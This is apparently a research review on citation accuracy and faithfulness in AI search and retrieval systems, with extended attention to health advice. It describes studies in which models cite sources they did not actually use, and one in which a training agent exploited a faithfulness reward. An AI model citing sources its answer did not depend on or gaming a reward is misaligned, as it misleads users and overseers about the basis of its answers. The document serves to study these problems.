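In the newest comparable audit, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AI Overviews, which people see without asking for them. They entered 3,611 questions from OpenAI's HealthBench into Google search and got an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. They then used a classifier called HallOumi to compare each paragraph or bullet point in the overviews with the pages Google cited for it.

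Only half of the 24,060 statements were compared with the pages they cited. Another 20.8% were factual claims without a citation. The rest were mostly headings and conversational text, or statements for which the team could not open all the cited pages. HallOumi rated 47.1% of the statements it could check as supported by the cited pages. One unsupported statement was advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages recommended.

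HallOumi was stricter than people, so the team corrected for its mistakes. Two people checked 100 statements. HallOumi accepted 76.1% of the statements that they accepted and wrongly accepted 9.1% of those that they rejected. If p is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi should therefore report

0.761 × p + 0.091 × (1 − p) = 0.471

which gives p = 0.380 / 0.670 = 56.7%. Because the correction depends on only 100 statements, the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 69%.

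This percentage leaves out claims without citations, which would lower recall under Liu and colleagues' definition. Including them lowers the share to about 40% (6,900 of 17,171 statements). Even that is slightly too high, because HallOumi passed a paragraph if the cited pages supported at least half of its factual sentences.

Other audits of AI Overviews have reached different figures. Agnoli and colleagues cite one by Oumi, the developer of HallOumi, that used the same classifier and found support for 67% of statements. Another used a different model to check answers to simpler, non-medical questions and found that only 11% of claims lacked support. Medical questions may well be harder to answer from sources, but we can't tell how much harder from these comparisons, because both the questions and the checking methods differed.

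### Partial support and short quotations

A claim that fails a strict test may still have some basis. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models relevant sections from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to answer 222 questions and attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. A language model then judged whether the quotations alone supported each claim.

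Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims. The quotations at least partially supported 97.7% of the claims but fully supported only 37.1%. The share of fully supported claims was 75.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. GPT-5-mini had the highest share, at 78.3%, and GPT-4.1-mini had the lowest, at 13.2%, partly because it left half of its claims without a citation.

The team then searched the sections each model had read for better quotations. With these, the share of fully supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1% for Claude Opus 5 and from 75.6% to 92.7% for GPT-5.4. So in most of Claude's failures, the guideline did support the claim, but Claude hadn't quoted enough of it. That still matters to a busy clinician who reads only the quotation, but it is a much smaller problem than advice with no basis in the guideline.

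The same answers from Claude Opus 5 would therefore score 37% if the quotation must fully support them, 85% if the guideline sections must fully support them, and 98% if partial support is enough. Scores for an open web search would probably be lower, because the team wrote these questions from the guidelines and so knew the answers were in them.

### Different checkers, different results

The choice of checker can change the result as much as the definition of support does. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, collected 11,943 claims for which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. More than half of the claims were medical. Three language models judged each claim against the video's transcript, title, description and upload date. Between 3.7% and 18.7% of claims were judged unsupported, depending on the judge and the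 subject.

Two of the judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, flagged just under 4% of the medical claims. The third, GPT-5.2, flagged at least 12% of claims in every subject. About two-thirds of its medical flags were for overstatement, meaning that the claim was more certain or more general than the video. The other two judges mainly flagged precise details that did not appear in the video. For example, if a video says that a supplement may help some people sleep and the answer says that it improves sleep, a strict judge will flag the claim but a lenient one may not. The strict reading seems better for health advice, because that difference may lead a patient to buy the supplement.

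Human raters did not settle which judge was right. GPT-5.2 agreed with one rater on 94% of claims and with the other on 82%, mostly because the second rater accepted claims that GPT-5.2 rated as overstated. Relying on transcripts made the results look somewhat worse than they were. When given the videos for a smaller sample, Gemini 3 Flash found support for about a quarter of the claims it had flagged, some of it in on-screen graphics and demonstrations. Few users will find such support themselves, because they can't search a video for a sentence as they can a web page.

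Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) measured the disagreement between checkers more directly in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, an audit of Reddit Answers, which writes answers from Reddit comments. They split answers into 2,000 small claims and looked for support for each claim in the comments the answer quoted, in other comments it listed as sources, and in similar comments from the same discussions that it had not shown. They counted a claim as unsupported only if all three searches failed.

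MiniCheck, a model built for checking facts against documents, flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported. GPT-4o-mini, a general model, flagged 11.0%. Both models flagged the same 8.7% of claims, which is about four-fifths of those GPT-4o-mini flagged but only 30% of those MiniCheck flagged. At least one model flagged 31.1% (28.8 + 11.0 − 8.7).

The true rate could be below 8.7% or above 31.1%, because both checkers can wrongly reject the same heavily paraphrased claim and both can miss the same error. Goyal and colleagues say that the true rate cannot be determined from these results. They are more confident in the ranking of subjects, because answers about personal finance had the highest unsupported rate under both checkers (37.5% and 13.5%).

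| Audit | Unit checked | Where support could come from | Share without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, four search engines | Sentence, cited or not | The sentence's own citations | 48.5% |
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o with web search | Statement | The sources given with the answer | About 30% |
| Agnoli and colleagues, AI Overviews | Paragraph or bullet point with a citation | The statement's own citations | 52.9%, or 43.3% after correction |
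| Zhang and colleagues, fourteen models | Sentence, cited or not | The attached quotations | 22% to 87% |
| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claim citing one video | The video's transcript and description | 3.7% to 18.7% |
| Goyal and colleagues, Reddit Answers | Single small claim | Quoted, listed or similar comments | 11.0% or 28.8% |

Readers cannot use the table to rank the systems. For example, Reddit Answers appears to do better than AI Overviews, but its claims were smaller and could be supported by comments that the user never saw.

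### True, supported and safe are different things

A supported claim can be false, because the source can be wrong. One question in the Reddit audit was how worrying a white blood cell count of 28.6, far above normal, is in someone who sweats at night. If a commenter had written that this was nothing to worry about, an answer repeating the comment would have counted as supported. A reader who opens the source may notice that it doesn't support a false claim, but if the source contains the same error, the claim will appear to be confirmed.

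A claim can be true even when the cited source doesn't support it. In one of Stanford HAI's examples, GPT-4 recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, an older type that sends current in one direction. The cited source discussed only the newer biphasic type, but 360 joules is the standard dose for the older machines, so the advice was right. The misgrounded answers in Magesh and colleagues' legal test were also right, though their citations didn't support them.

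Agnoli and colleagues scored AI Overviews for accuracy and completeness, using criteria physicians had written for every question. The share of statements in an Overview that its sources supported had almost no correlation with its score (0.01). Overviews without citations scored 40.4% on average, and those with citations scored 39.2%. One possible explanation is post-rationalization, in which the model answers first and finds sources afterwards.

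Automated checkers produced both the support ratings and the quality scores, and their mistakes would make any real relationship look weaker. On shorter questions, the correlation was slightly positive (0.06). The comparison was between whole overviews, so the unsupported statements within an overview could still be the ones most likely to be wrong. Even so, a reader who finds that an overview's citations support its statements has learned very little about whether the overview as a whole is good advice.

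Support rates also don't measure how dangerous a mistake is, because they give a sentence about drug monitoring the same weight as one about how long to hold a cold pack on a bruise. For 2,065 of the questions, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews contained at least one such claim. One example was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

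Omissions do not lower citation precision or recall. AI Overviews earned 21.6% of the points available for completeness, and 89% of the accuracy points they lost were for missing content. If the invented answer about the child's head injury stopped after its first sentence, both citation scores would be 100%, but the parent would not learn when to see a doctor.

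## Did the model use the source it cites?

A source can fully support an answer even if the model never relied on it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe with the blood thinner warfarin. The model learned in training that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, and it would have given the same warning without any documents. One of the retrieved pages also contains this warning, so the model cites it. The citation passes every check in the previous section, even though the page didn't influence the advice.

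A citation is faithful if the model's claim depended on the cited source. In post-rationalization, the model cites a source that its claim did not depend on. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why the two are hard to tell apart. In its example, a model answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany, and it has two passages, one that names Berlin as the capital and one that praises the city's nightlife. If the model cites the nightlife passage, anyone can see the mistake. If it cites the other passage, the answer may have come from that passage or from the model's training, and the text is identical either way.

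To check whether a model used the source it cites, researchers change the passages and ask again. According to Wallat and colleagues, if a citation is faithful, changing the relevant fact in the cited passage should change the answer, or at least the way the model arrives at it. Adding irrelevant text elsewhere should not change the citation.

### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tried the second test on Command R+, a model that the company Cohere built for RAG. It has 104 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The planting test has four steps:

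1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words that carried a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and add them to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answers the same question again with the altered passage in front of it.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for those words.

A model that cites passages for their content should ignore the words "Emperor penguin" added to the end of an unrelated text. When the researchers added them to a random passage, Command R+ cited that passage 12% of the time. The rate was 57% for passages that the model had considered relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages that it had cited for something else. These rates cover only the 63–70% of cases in which the same words reappeared in the new answer.

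The paper's headline figure of 57% is a raw rate, so it does not show how often the model would have cited those passages without the planted words.

### A repeat with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added the missing comparison. They measure

effect of planting = citation rate with the planted words − citation rate without them

The researchers mainly tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. In one example, they asked it who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage from an article about him. The researchers then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

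The table gives the results for words planted in passages that the model had retrieved but not cited. The first three datasets use Wikipedia and the last uses other web text.

| Dataset | Cited with planted words | Cited without them | Effect of planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 0 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 0 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 0 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 0 | 2.9% |

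The zeros follow from the design. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt exactly. Because the researchers had switched off randomness in the model's output, the model then repeats its original answer, which did not cite the passage for this claim.

The control mattered much more when the researchers planted words in passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited these passages every time, because the researchers had selected them for being cited. With the planted words, it cited them in 79% to 90% of cases, so planting lowered the rate by 10 to 21 percentage points. Without the control, the 79% to 90% would have looked like widespread post-rationalization. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the planted claim, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 points, although three of the four datasets had few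 usable questions for this version.

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions. Across all three datasets the count is 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. The test does not establish that all of these are unfaithful, because the model may have taken Ledger's name from the right passage the first time and followed the matching words the second time. The researchers concede that the altered passage does contain the words in the answer. Their prompt told the model to use only the passages, so citing the cartoon could count as following the prompt. They did not check by hand how often that explanation fits.

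A citation that doesn't change is also weak evidence that the model used the source, because a model can already know an answer and still cite the best matching passage every time. So the true rate of post-rationalization could be higher or lower than the table suggests. The test does show that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a worse source.

### Changing the fact itself

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a number that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, usually a date, and replaced it throughout the passages with a false one. If the model then gave the false number, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had answered from memory.

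One model still wrote that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 and cited two passages, although they had been altered to give the year as 1866. It also wrote that Apple released the first iPhone on June 29, 1967. That answer is absurd, but its citation is faithful because the model took the date from the altered passages.

Six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters drew between 1.2% and 15.7% of their claims from memory. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of those claims still carried a citation. The share of claims from memory rose with size within the Qwen family, from 1.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest. The team did not test the far larger models behind today's chatbots, so it is unknown whether the share keeps rising in them.

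The rate also depended on how implausible the false date was. The 14-billion-parameter model answered from memory in 8.5% of cases when the date was two to five years off, and in 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years off. Rejecting a wildly wrong date is good judgement, so the smaller figure is probably the better estimate of post-rationalization. An earlier version of the experiment left the true date in passage titles, where the models could read it, and this roughly doubled the rates in most conditions.

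In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave both the date from the passages and the date it remembered, and warned that the source might be wrong. This is more useful than either following the passage or ignoring it, because the reader knows there is something to check.

Automatic support checkers did no better than chance at telling whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the passages. Abbas and colleagues had removed the true date from every passage, so the small checking programs they used had apparently missed a plain contradiction, which a person who opened the passage could have seen. Their own explanation, that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with it, cannot account for this result, but it does hold for ordinary use, where nobody has edited the passages. A source that matches the model's memory then does support the claim, and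 reading it won't reveal whether the model used it.

### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model instead of only comparing its answers. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" twice, once with a sentence that answered the question and once with an unrelated sentence. They then copied the output of individual internal components from one run into the other. After each swap, they measured how far the model's preference had shifted between opening a citation bracket and simply ending the sentence.

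Many components contributed to the decision to cite, and none controlled it alone, though disrupting some of them individually removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour. An important early step was matching names. The model detected that "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question, and passed that signal to later layers. Swapping the internal signal at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was worded the same in both runs.

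The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on its decision to cite the document. It should have been central if the model cited the document because it took the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model decides whether to cite through a shortcut that runs alongside the process that produces the answer. This fits the Heath Ledger example, where matching words were enough to move a citation. A similar shortcut could lead a medical system to cite a page that names the right drug but doesn't answer the question about it.

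The evidence for two separate processes is incomplete. The researchers did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap. They also tested only one small model and gave it a single document to cite or not, which is a simpler decision than choosing among several.

However, the researchers could control whether the model added citations. Strengthening the components they had found made it add more than 90% of the citations it had missed, and weakening them removed 9 of 13 unwanted ones. This could make a system cite more consistently, but it doesn't make the answer depend on the cited document.

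### Can training make citations faithful?

Rewarding correct answers does not seem to be enough to improve citation. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other teams had built from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using reinforcement learning. In this training, a model tries many answers and earns a reward when an automatic check finds the final answer correct. None of the agents cited significantly better than the original model on any of the four datasets. R-Search did worse on RAGTruth, where the effect of planting rose from 2.9% to 5.9%.

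One would expect this result, because these agents aren't penalized for citing the wrong passage. But the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed a small improvement. It also gave the agents five fixed passages, whereas they normally run their own searches. The questions were mostly trivia, and Search-R1 had trained on some questions from the same collection.

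Rewarding faithful reasoning directly looks more promising. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed VERITAS, a training method that adds a small reward when the agent's reasoning after a search makes proper use of what the search found. Across seven sets of general questions, the average score for proper use of search results rose from 60.8% to 69.7%, and the share of correct answers rose from 43.1% to 44.7%.

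When the researchers gave the new reward from the start, the faithfulness score reached 76.6% but accuracy was only 43.3%. They think the agent had learned to exploit the reward before it had explored better ways of answering, so they rewarded only correct answers at first and phased in the new reward later.

The same scoring model supplied the reward and measured most of the improvement, so part of the gain may reflect the agent learning to produce what that model scores highly. VERITAS also scores the agent's reasoning but not its citations, so an agent could reason carefully from one document and then cite another. Khan and Bhuyan propose using their planting test during training and penalising the model whenever its citation follows the planted words, but they have not tried it.

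### Is a supporting source enough?

A reader might reasonably not care whether the model used the source it cites. If the cited guideline lists ibuprofen and warfarin as a dangerous combination, it supports the model's warning even if the model learned of the danger elsewhere. Similarly, a lawyer may remember a rule and then look up a case to cite, and a judge would not object as long as the case supports the rule.

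Looking for sources after writing an answer can even improve the citations. *MedCite* (2025) describes a medical system that retrieves documents, writes an answer with citations, and then searches again for better sources for each statement. Its citations were better than those of systems that cited only while writing or only afterwards. Some of the final sources cannot have influenced the answer, because the system found them after writing it, but they still help a patient who wants to check a statement.

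The best reply to this objection is that an answer fixed in advance will not change when the evidence contradicts it. If every retrieved page contradicts the answer, a careful reader can still catch the mistake. The risk is greater when the pages contradict each other. Suppose a new guideline has halved the maximum dose of a drug, but the search also returns an old leaflet with the old dose. A model that learned the old dose can repeat it and cite the leaflet. The reader opens the leaflet, finds the same dose, and has no reason to look further. The answer passes the support check even though its sourcing is selective.

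Faithfulness also matters to whoever runs the system. A hospital that updates its protocol expects the answers to change with it. If some answers come from the model's memory, replacing the document won't correct them.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested how often six models keep their own answer when a reference page contradicts it. The models were given a page for each of 1,294 questions, including 249 about drug doses. When the page was right and the model's own answer was wrong, the models kept the wrong answer only 4% to 7% of the time. When the researchers put a false value in the page and the model's own answer was right, the models adopted the false value 31% to 63% of the time.

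One question was about the maximum daily dose of the antipsychotic olanzapine for agitation. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document and corrected itself to 30 mg when the reference page gave that figure. When the researchers changed the page to 45 mg, it answered 45 mg, but when they changed it to 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg. A system that behaves like this rejects an absurd dose but repeats a plausible overdose, and its answer would still match the page it cites.

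Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, found that models also followed medical evidence in more extreme conditions. They took 203 questions about clinical trials and replaced the treatment in both the question and the trial reports, sometimes with heroin or mustard gas. Nine models mostly reported the altered results as if the treatments were real. Even with a prompt that encouraged scepticism, each model's share of "uncertain" answers rose by less than 13 percentage points on average. The questions asked what the studies showed, and reporting a result is not quite the same as recommending the treatment, but a patient could easily miss that distinction.

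These experiments weaken the idea that models usually make up their minds before reading. They also show that faithfulness alone is a poor safety goal, because a model that always follows its sources is only as safe as they are. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that how far a model should trust retrieved text depends on how often that text is right. If p is the share of passages that are right, a system with a fixed rule has an expected score of

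p × (score with right passages) + (1 − p) × (score with wrong passages)

A system's score is its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. With one recent Qwen model, methods that followed the retrieved passages or let the model decide whether to follow them scored 64 to 72 when the passages were right and −57 to −74 when they were wrong. Without passages, the model scored about −1. At the midpoints of those ranges, using the passages is better than answering without them once about half of them are right. A well-kept collection of guidelines should easily meet that standard, but an open web search on a contested health question may not. The score counts all errors equally, although some medical errors do more harm than others.

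### Medical and legal questions

No one seems to have used a planting or substitution test to check whether citations in medical or legal answers are faithful. *ClashEval* and the study with altered trials tested whether medical answers followed the supplied text, but not whether a particular citation reflected what the model had used. The existing evidence is only indirect. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy hardly depended on whether the passage it cited was relevant, as one would expect if it chose its citations separately from its answers.

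In law, the closest evidence comes from *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), which tested ChatGPT, Meta AI and Perplexity on 60 contract law cases. All three did fairly well on long-established principles and much worse on rules that India's Specific Relief (Amendment) Act changed in 2018. Models would fail this way if they had already settled on answers from older case law, or if their searches returned mostly old cases. The researchers say that their design cannot separate the two. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) is more controlled. It subtly alters legal texts, for example by moving the date a provision takes effect, and examines whether the changes mislead models, which is a different question from whether their citations are faithful.

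The substitution test would work for both health and legal advice, since it needs only a number that appears in both the source and the answer, such as a drug dose or a filing deadline. If the model answered from outdated training data in those cases, it could cause real harm.

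## How does bad advice come from real sources?

Advice can be wrong even when every cited source exists, supports the sentence that cites it and influenced the answer. The search may return pages from businesses that sell the treatment, or pages that agree with the way the question was worded. The model may give a weak study the same weight as a strong one. It may also apply a sound guideline to a patient the guideline doesn't cover, or repeat an outdated one.

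### One answer with four accurate citations

In an invented example, a 52-year-old woman has a small tumour in one breast. She carries no mutation that raises her risk, and her surgeon has offered to remove only the tumour and follow up with radiotherapy. She asks a chatbot with web search, "Why is a double mastectomy the safest option?" The answer suggests asking her surgeon for one and gives four reasons, each with a citation.

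| Sentence in the answer | Cited page | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Double mastectomy with reconstruction is a routine operation with good results. | A private clinic's page on breast surgery | The clinic sells the operation. |
| Many women choose it because they worry about cancer coming back. | A hospital's page on the pros and cons | According to the same page, it doesn't help most women live longer. |
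| In one study, women who had both breasts removed lived longer. | A journal article | The women who chose the operation were younger and healthier to begin with. |
| Guidelines recommend discussing the operation with women at high risk. | A guideline | "High risk" here means carrying certain mutations, and she has none. |

Each page contains what the answer attributes to it, so the answer would score 100% on both citation precision and recall. But for a woman like her, removing only the tumour and adding radiotherapy generally offers the same chance of survival as the bigger operation, with an easier recovery. She might still choose the bigger operation for personal reasons, but she now wrongly believes that it is safer.

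The problem starts with the search, because the clinic wrote its page to rank well for questions like hers, and the word "safest" brings up pages that recommend the operation. The model then takes only the part of the hospital's balanced page that fits the question as she worded it. It reports the study without mentioning who took part. She carries no mutation, but the model doesn't have that information when it reports the guideline.

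*Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (Wong, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a real example from Google's AI Overviews. When the researchers searched for "should i get double mastectomy", the overview cited a source to say that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as fear of a recurrence. But according to that source, the operation prevents recurrence no better than less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with specific mutations.

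### Pages with something to sell

Jeremy Snyder and colleagues at Simon Fraser University asked six chatbots about stem cells for Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, with questions such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" Companies sell stem cell treatments for all three conditions, but researchers have yet to confirm that they help. The university's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that 23.4% of the links in the answers led to businesses selling treatments.

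The study, published in the BMJ journal *Connections Digital Health & AI*, covered 5,025 links in answers to 540 queries from five cities. The average answer had about nine links, two of them to sellers. Research institutions accounted for 49.1% of the links, and government and other public institutions for 3.7%.

In Meta's Llama, 53% of links went to sellers, compared with 28% in Gemini, 24% in ChatGPT, 8% in DeepSeek, 4% in Claude and 0.8% in Grok. All six drew on the same public web, so the differences probably come from how each system searches and selects pages.

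Of the links to sellers, 17.3%, or roughly 200, led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that none of the questions mentioned. The researchers believe that these clinics published pages on stem cells only to appear in related searches. Some clinics may instead have been responding to parents who asked about stem cells. In either case, businesses with other services to sell became sources on stem cells.

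These figures describe the links rather than the advice, and a chatbot can cite a clinic's page while still warning that the treatment is unproven. But earlier research found that clinics selling unproven stem cell treatments exaggerate the benefits and play down the risks, so their pages are a poor basis for an answer.

### Questions that attract agreement

A question that assumes its own answer can change which pages the system finds. Wong and colleagues asked Google and the AI search engine Perplexity why each of 28 medical procedures is safe, and also why it is dangerous. They compared the two sets of cited pages using the Jaccard similarity:

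similarity = pages cited in both answers / all different pages cited in either answer

The average overlap in cited pages was 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. If two answers each cite seven pages, an overlap of 0.16 means they share about two. Some of the difference in sources could be ordinary variation, because AI search engines may also change their sources when someone repeats a question. Even when both answers cited the same page, they drew on very different parts of it.

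The wording of a search also affected whether the answer mentioned that a diagnosis is disputed. The team chose 13 conditions that the medical literature largely treats as controversial. Every answer mentioned the controversy when the team searched for the condition's name alone, but only 56% of Google's answers and 69% of Perplexity's did when the team searched for its symptoms, which presupposes that the condition exists.

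In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested eight models without a search step. They gave the models abstracts of clinical trials that experts had selected for reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The models used the same abstracts to answer pairs of questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Another model judged whether each answer reported the outcome as higher, lower, the same or uncertain with the treatment.

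Answers to the positive and opposite wordings of a question agreed in 72.0% of pairs, compared with 76.2% when the team asked the positive version twice. The opposite wording therefore added about four percentage points of disagreement to a baseline of about 24, some of which may be the judge's mistakes. In conversations where the user pressed the same view over four messages, the wording added 7.7 points. Using plain rather than technical language made no significant difference.

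The citations hardly changed with the wording. The overlap between the trials cited in two answers was at most 0.04 lower for opposite questions than for repeated ones. Two patients could therefore read different conclusions with much the same references. *FramingQA* (2026) also reports that models answer inconsistently from the same evidence when the question contains an assumption.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, found no statistically significant association between the tone of a question and the tone of the AI overview that answered it (p = 0.08). In April 2025 they entered 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy into Google, most of them taken from real searches. The test covered the 118 topics for which they could compare the overviews for a neutral, a positive and a negative version of the question, such as whether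 infants can have juice, whether juice is safe for them and whether it is unsafe.

The two results are compatible. "Why is hysterectomy dangerous?" assumes that it is dangerous, while "Is it unsafe for infants to have juice?" leaves the answer open. Hu and colleagues also rated the overall tone of each answer, which can stay the same even when the answer omits an important fact. The risk is probably greatest for people whose question already contains a mistaken belief, who are also the people who most need a correction.

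### Weak evidence beside strong evidence

Even a neutral question can lead to bad advice if the model gives all evidence equal weight. In February 2025, a team led by a UCLA researcher asked five chatbots 50 health questions each. The team judged about half of the 250 answers problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* reports that the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition.

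One fault was false balance, or giving scientific and unscientific claims equal weight. HealthDay's *Study finds AI chatbots can give misleading health advice* reports that chatbots asked about alternatives to chemotherapy often acknowledged that these were unproven but still suggested acupuncture, herbal remedies and special diets. Some pointed people to clinics that offer them. The chatbots also invented references, so they probably wrote many of the answers from memory. The audit suggests that models handle weak evidence badly, but it doesn't show that retrieval is the reason.

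A hoax links the problem more closely to retrieval. In 2024, researchers invented an eye condition called "bixonimania" and posted fake studies that blamed it on too much screen time. They named a nonexistent university in the papers and stated openly that the work was made up. Within weeks, chatbots were presenting the condition as real to people who described their symptoms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Companies usually take months to train and release a new model, so the chatbots had presumably found the papers through a web search. A closed-book model could not have named a condition invented after its training ended.

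Retracted papers are a more common hazard. Journals retract a paper when they can no longer vouch for it, for instance because of serious errors or misconduct, but the text usually stays online. *AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 93 questions, each about a different retracted paper on stem cells.

| Model | Answers that used a retracted paper | Answers that noted the retraction | Answers with invented references |
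|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

ChatGPT-4o gave no warning in 38% of the answers that used a retracted paper (28 of 74), and Grok 3 gave none in 54% (37 of 69). DeepSeek almost never used retracted papers, mostly because it invented references instead. A user who searched for the invented titles would usually have found nothing, although some searches turned up the retracted paper. Most of ChatGPT's references led to a real paper with the stated conclusion.

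The questions were about which study had reached a particular conclusion, so naming the retracted paper was the right answer as long as the model added a warning. Patients rarely ask such questions. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Hammer, 2026) also tested requests for topic overviews, which are closer to ordinary use. The tests ran between June and September 2025 and covered nine free tools and 15 retracted papers. Microsoft Copilot's overviews included the retracted paper without a warning for two of the 15, ChatGPT 5's for three, and Claude's and Perplexity's for six each. SciSpace, a tool for researchers, had the worst result, with eight.

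The team also asked each tool to summarise the paper and to state whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 got all five tasks right for eight papers. Three tools marketed for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did so for none. Hammer suggests that these tools may rely on databases updated too rarely to capture retractions. Ten of the 15 papers were the ten most cited retracted papers, so a search was unusually likely to return them. In a similar test by MIT Technology Review, quoted by the blog beSpacific, the research tool Elicit referred to five of 21 retracted papers, Perplexity to 11 and Ai2 ScholarQA to 17.

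### Good sources for someone else

An accurate source can mislead a person it was not written for. Wong and colleagues describe searches about trans men that returned information about trans women, even though the answer defined the term correctly. A search for the most common cancer among millennials returned the cancers that millennials get more often than other generations do, which are not necessarily the ones they get most often. A reader could therefore worry about the wrong disease.

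A short query rarely includes the person's age, other illnesses or medication. An answer can allow for this by stating whom its advice applies to, or by recommending a doctor. In the audit by Hu and colleagues, Google's AI Overviews appeared for 84% of the 1,508 questions, but only 11% of those overviews suggested consulting a health professional. Not every question calls for that suggestion, and the researchers acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for when it is necessary. But even on the yes-or-no questions they reworded, many of which asked directly whether something is safe, only 13% to 21% of overviews clearly told the reader to consult someone.

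The audit also compared the overviews with featured snippets, passages that Google takes from a single web page and displays near the top of the results. The two were inconsistent on 32.3% of the 322 results pages that had both. For readers who looked only at the highlighted text, the figure was 40.7%.

Only about six pairs (1.8%) contradicted each other outright. In 18.7% of pairs, the numbers didn't match, such as how long something lasts. This was especially common when the question began with "when". Another 11.8% differed in other ways, such as how serious they made a risk sound or which conditions they attached, including age limits and allergies. One conflict concerned feta cheese in pregnancy, where a missing condition could matter a great deal because feta can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage.

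The audit did not establish which of the inconsistent answers was right, so the inconsistency it found is not an error rate. Both answers can be right for different readers, but a parent who sees only one cannot tell that the advice depends on something it doesn't mention.

A guideline may also suit the patient but be out of date. Retrieval can help, as it did in the study of antibiotics before dental procedures, but only if the search finds the newest version. Nobody seems to have measured how often health chatbots apply a guideline to the wrong patient. Researchers would need to know much more about the people asking than a search query contains.

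### Does retrieval cause these errors or pass them on?

Clinics' pages were prominent in ordinary search results before chatbots could search the web. In April 2023, Chen, Li and colleagues collected common questions about stem cell therapy from Google (*Using A Google Web Search Analysis to Assess the Utility of ChatGPT*, 2023). For five of the top ten, Google's answer came from a medical practice with no clear academic ties. The answer on safety came from a clinic that cited its own study. The team also put the ten questions to ChatGPT, which then normally answered from its training. It named government sources for five and academic sources for four.

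This comparison seems to favour the closed-book answers, but a model that cannot look anything up can name a respectable source even if its information came from elsewhere. The Simon Fraser University figures include no comparison with ordinary search or closed-book answers, so we cannot tell from them whether a parent who asks a chatbot about stem cells sees more sellers' pages than one who uses a search engine.

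Hu and colleagues' comparison with ordinary search favours the AI Overviews. They rated the credibility of the 144 websites that appeared most often. Online shops and social media, which they rated as low-credibility, made up 17% of these sources in the overviews and 35% in the ordinary links. But they rated clinics as highly credible and other health care providers as medium, so a page from a stem cell clinic would not have counted as low-credibility in either set of results.

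Google also appears to filter out some bad answers after writing them. In the code of the results pages, the researchers found 157 overviews that Google had not displayed. Of these, 16% had little relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones. The hidden overviews also conflicted with the featured snippet more often, and many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material.

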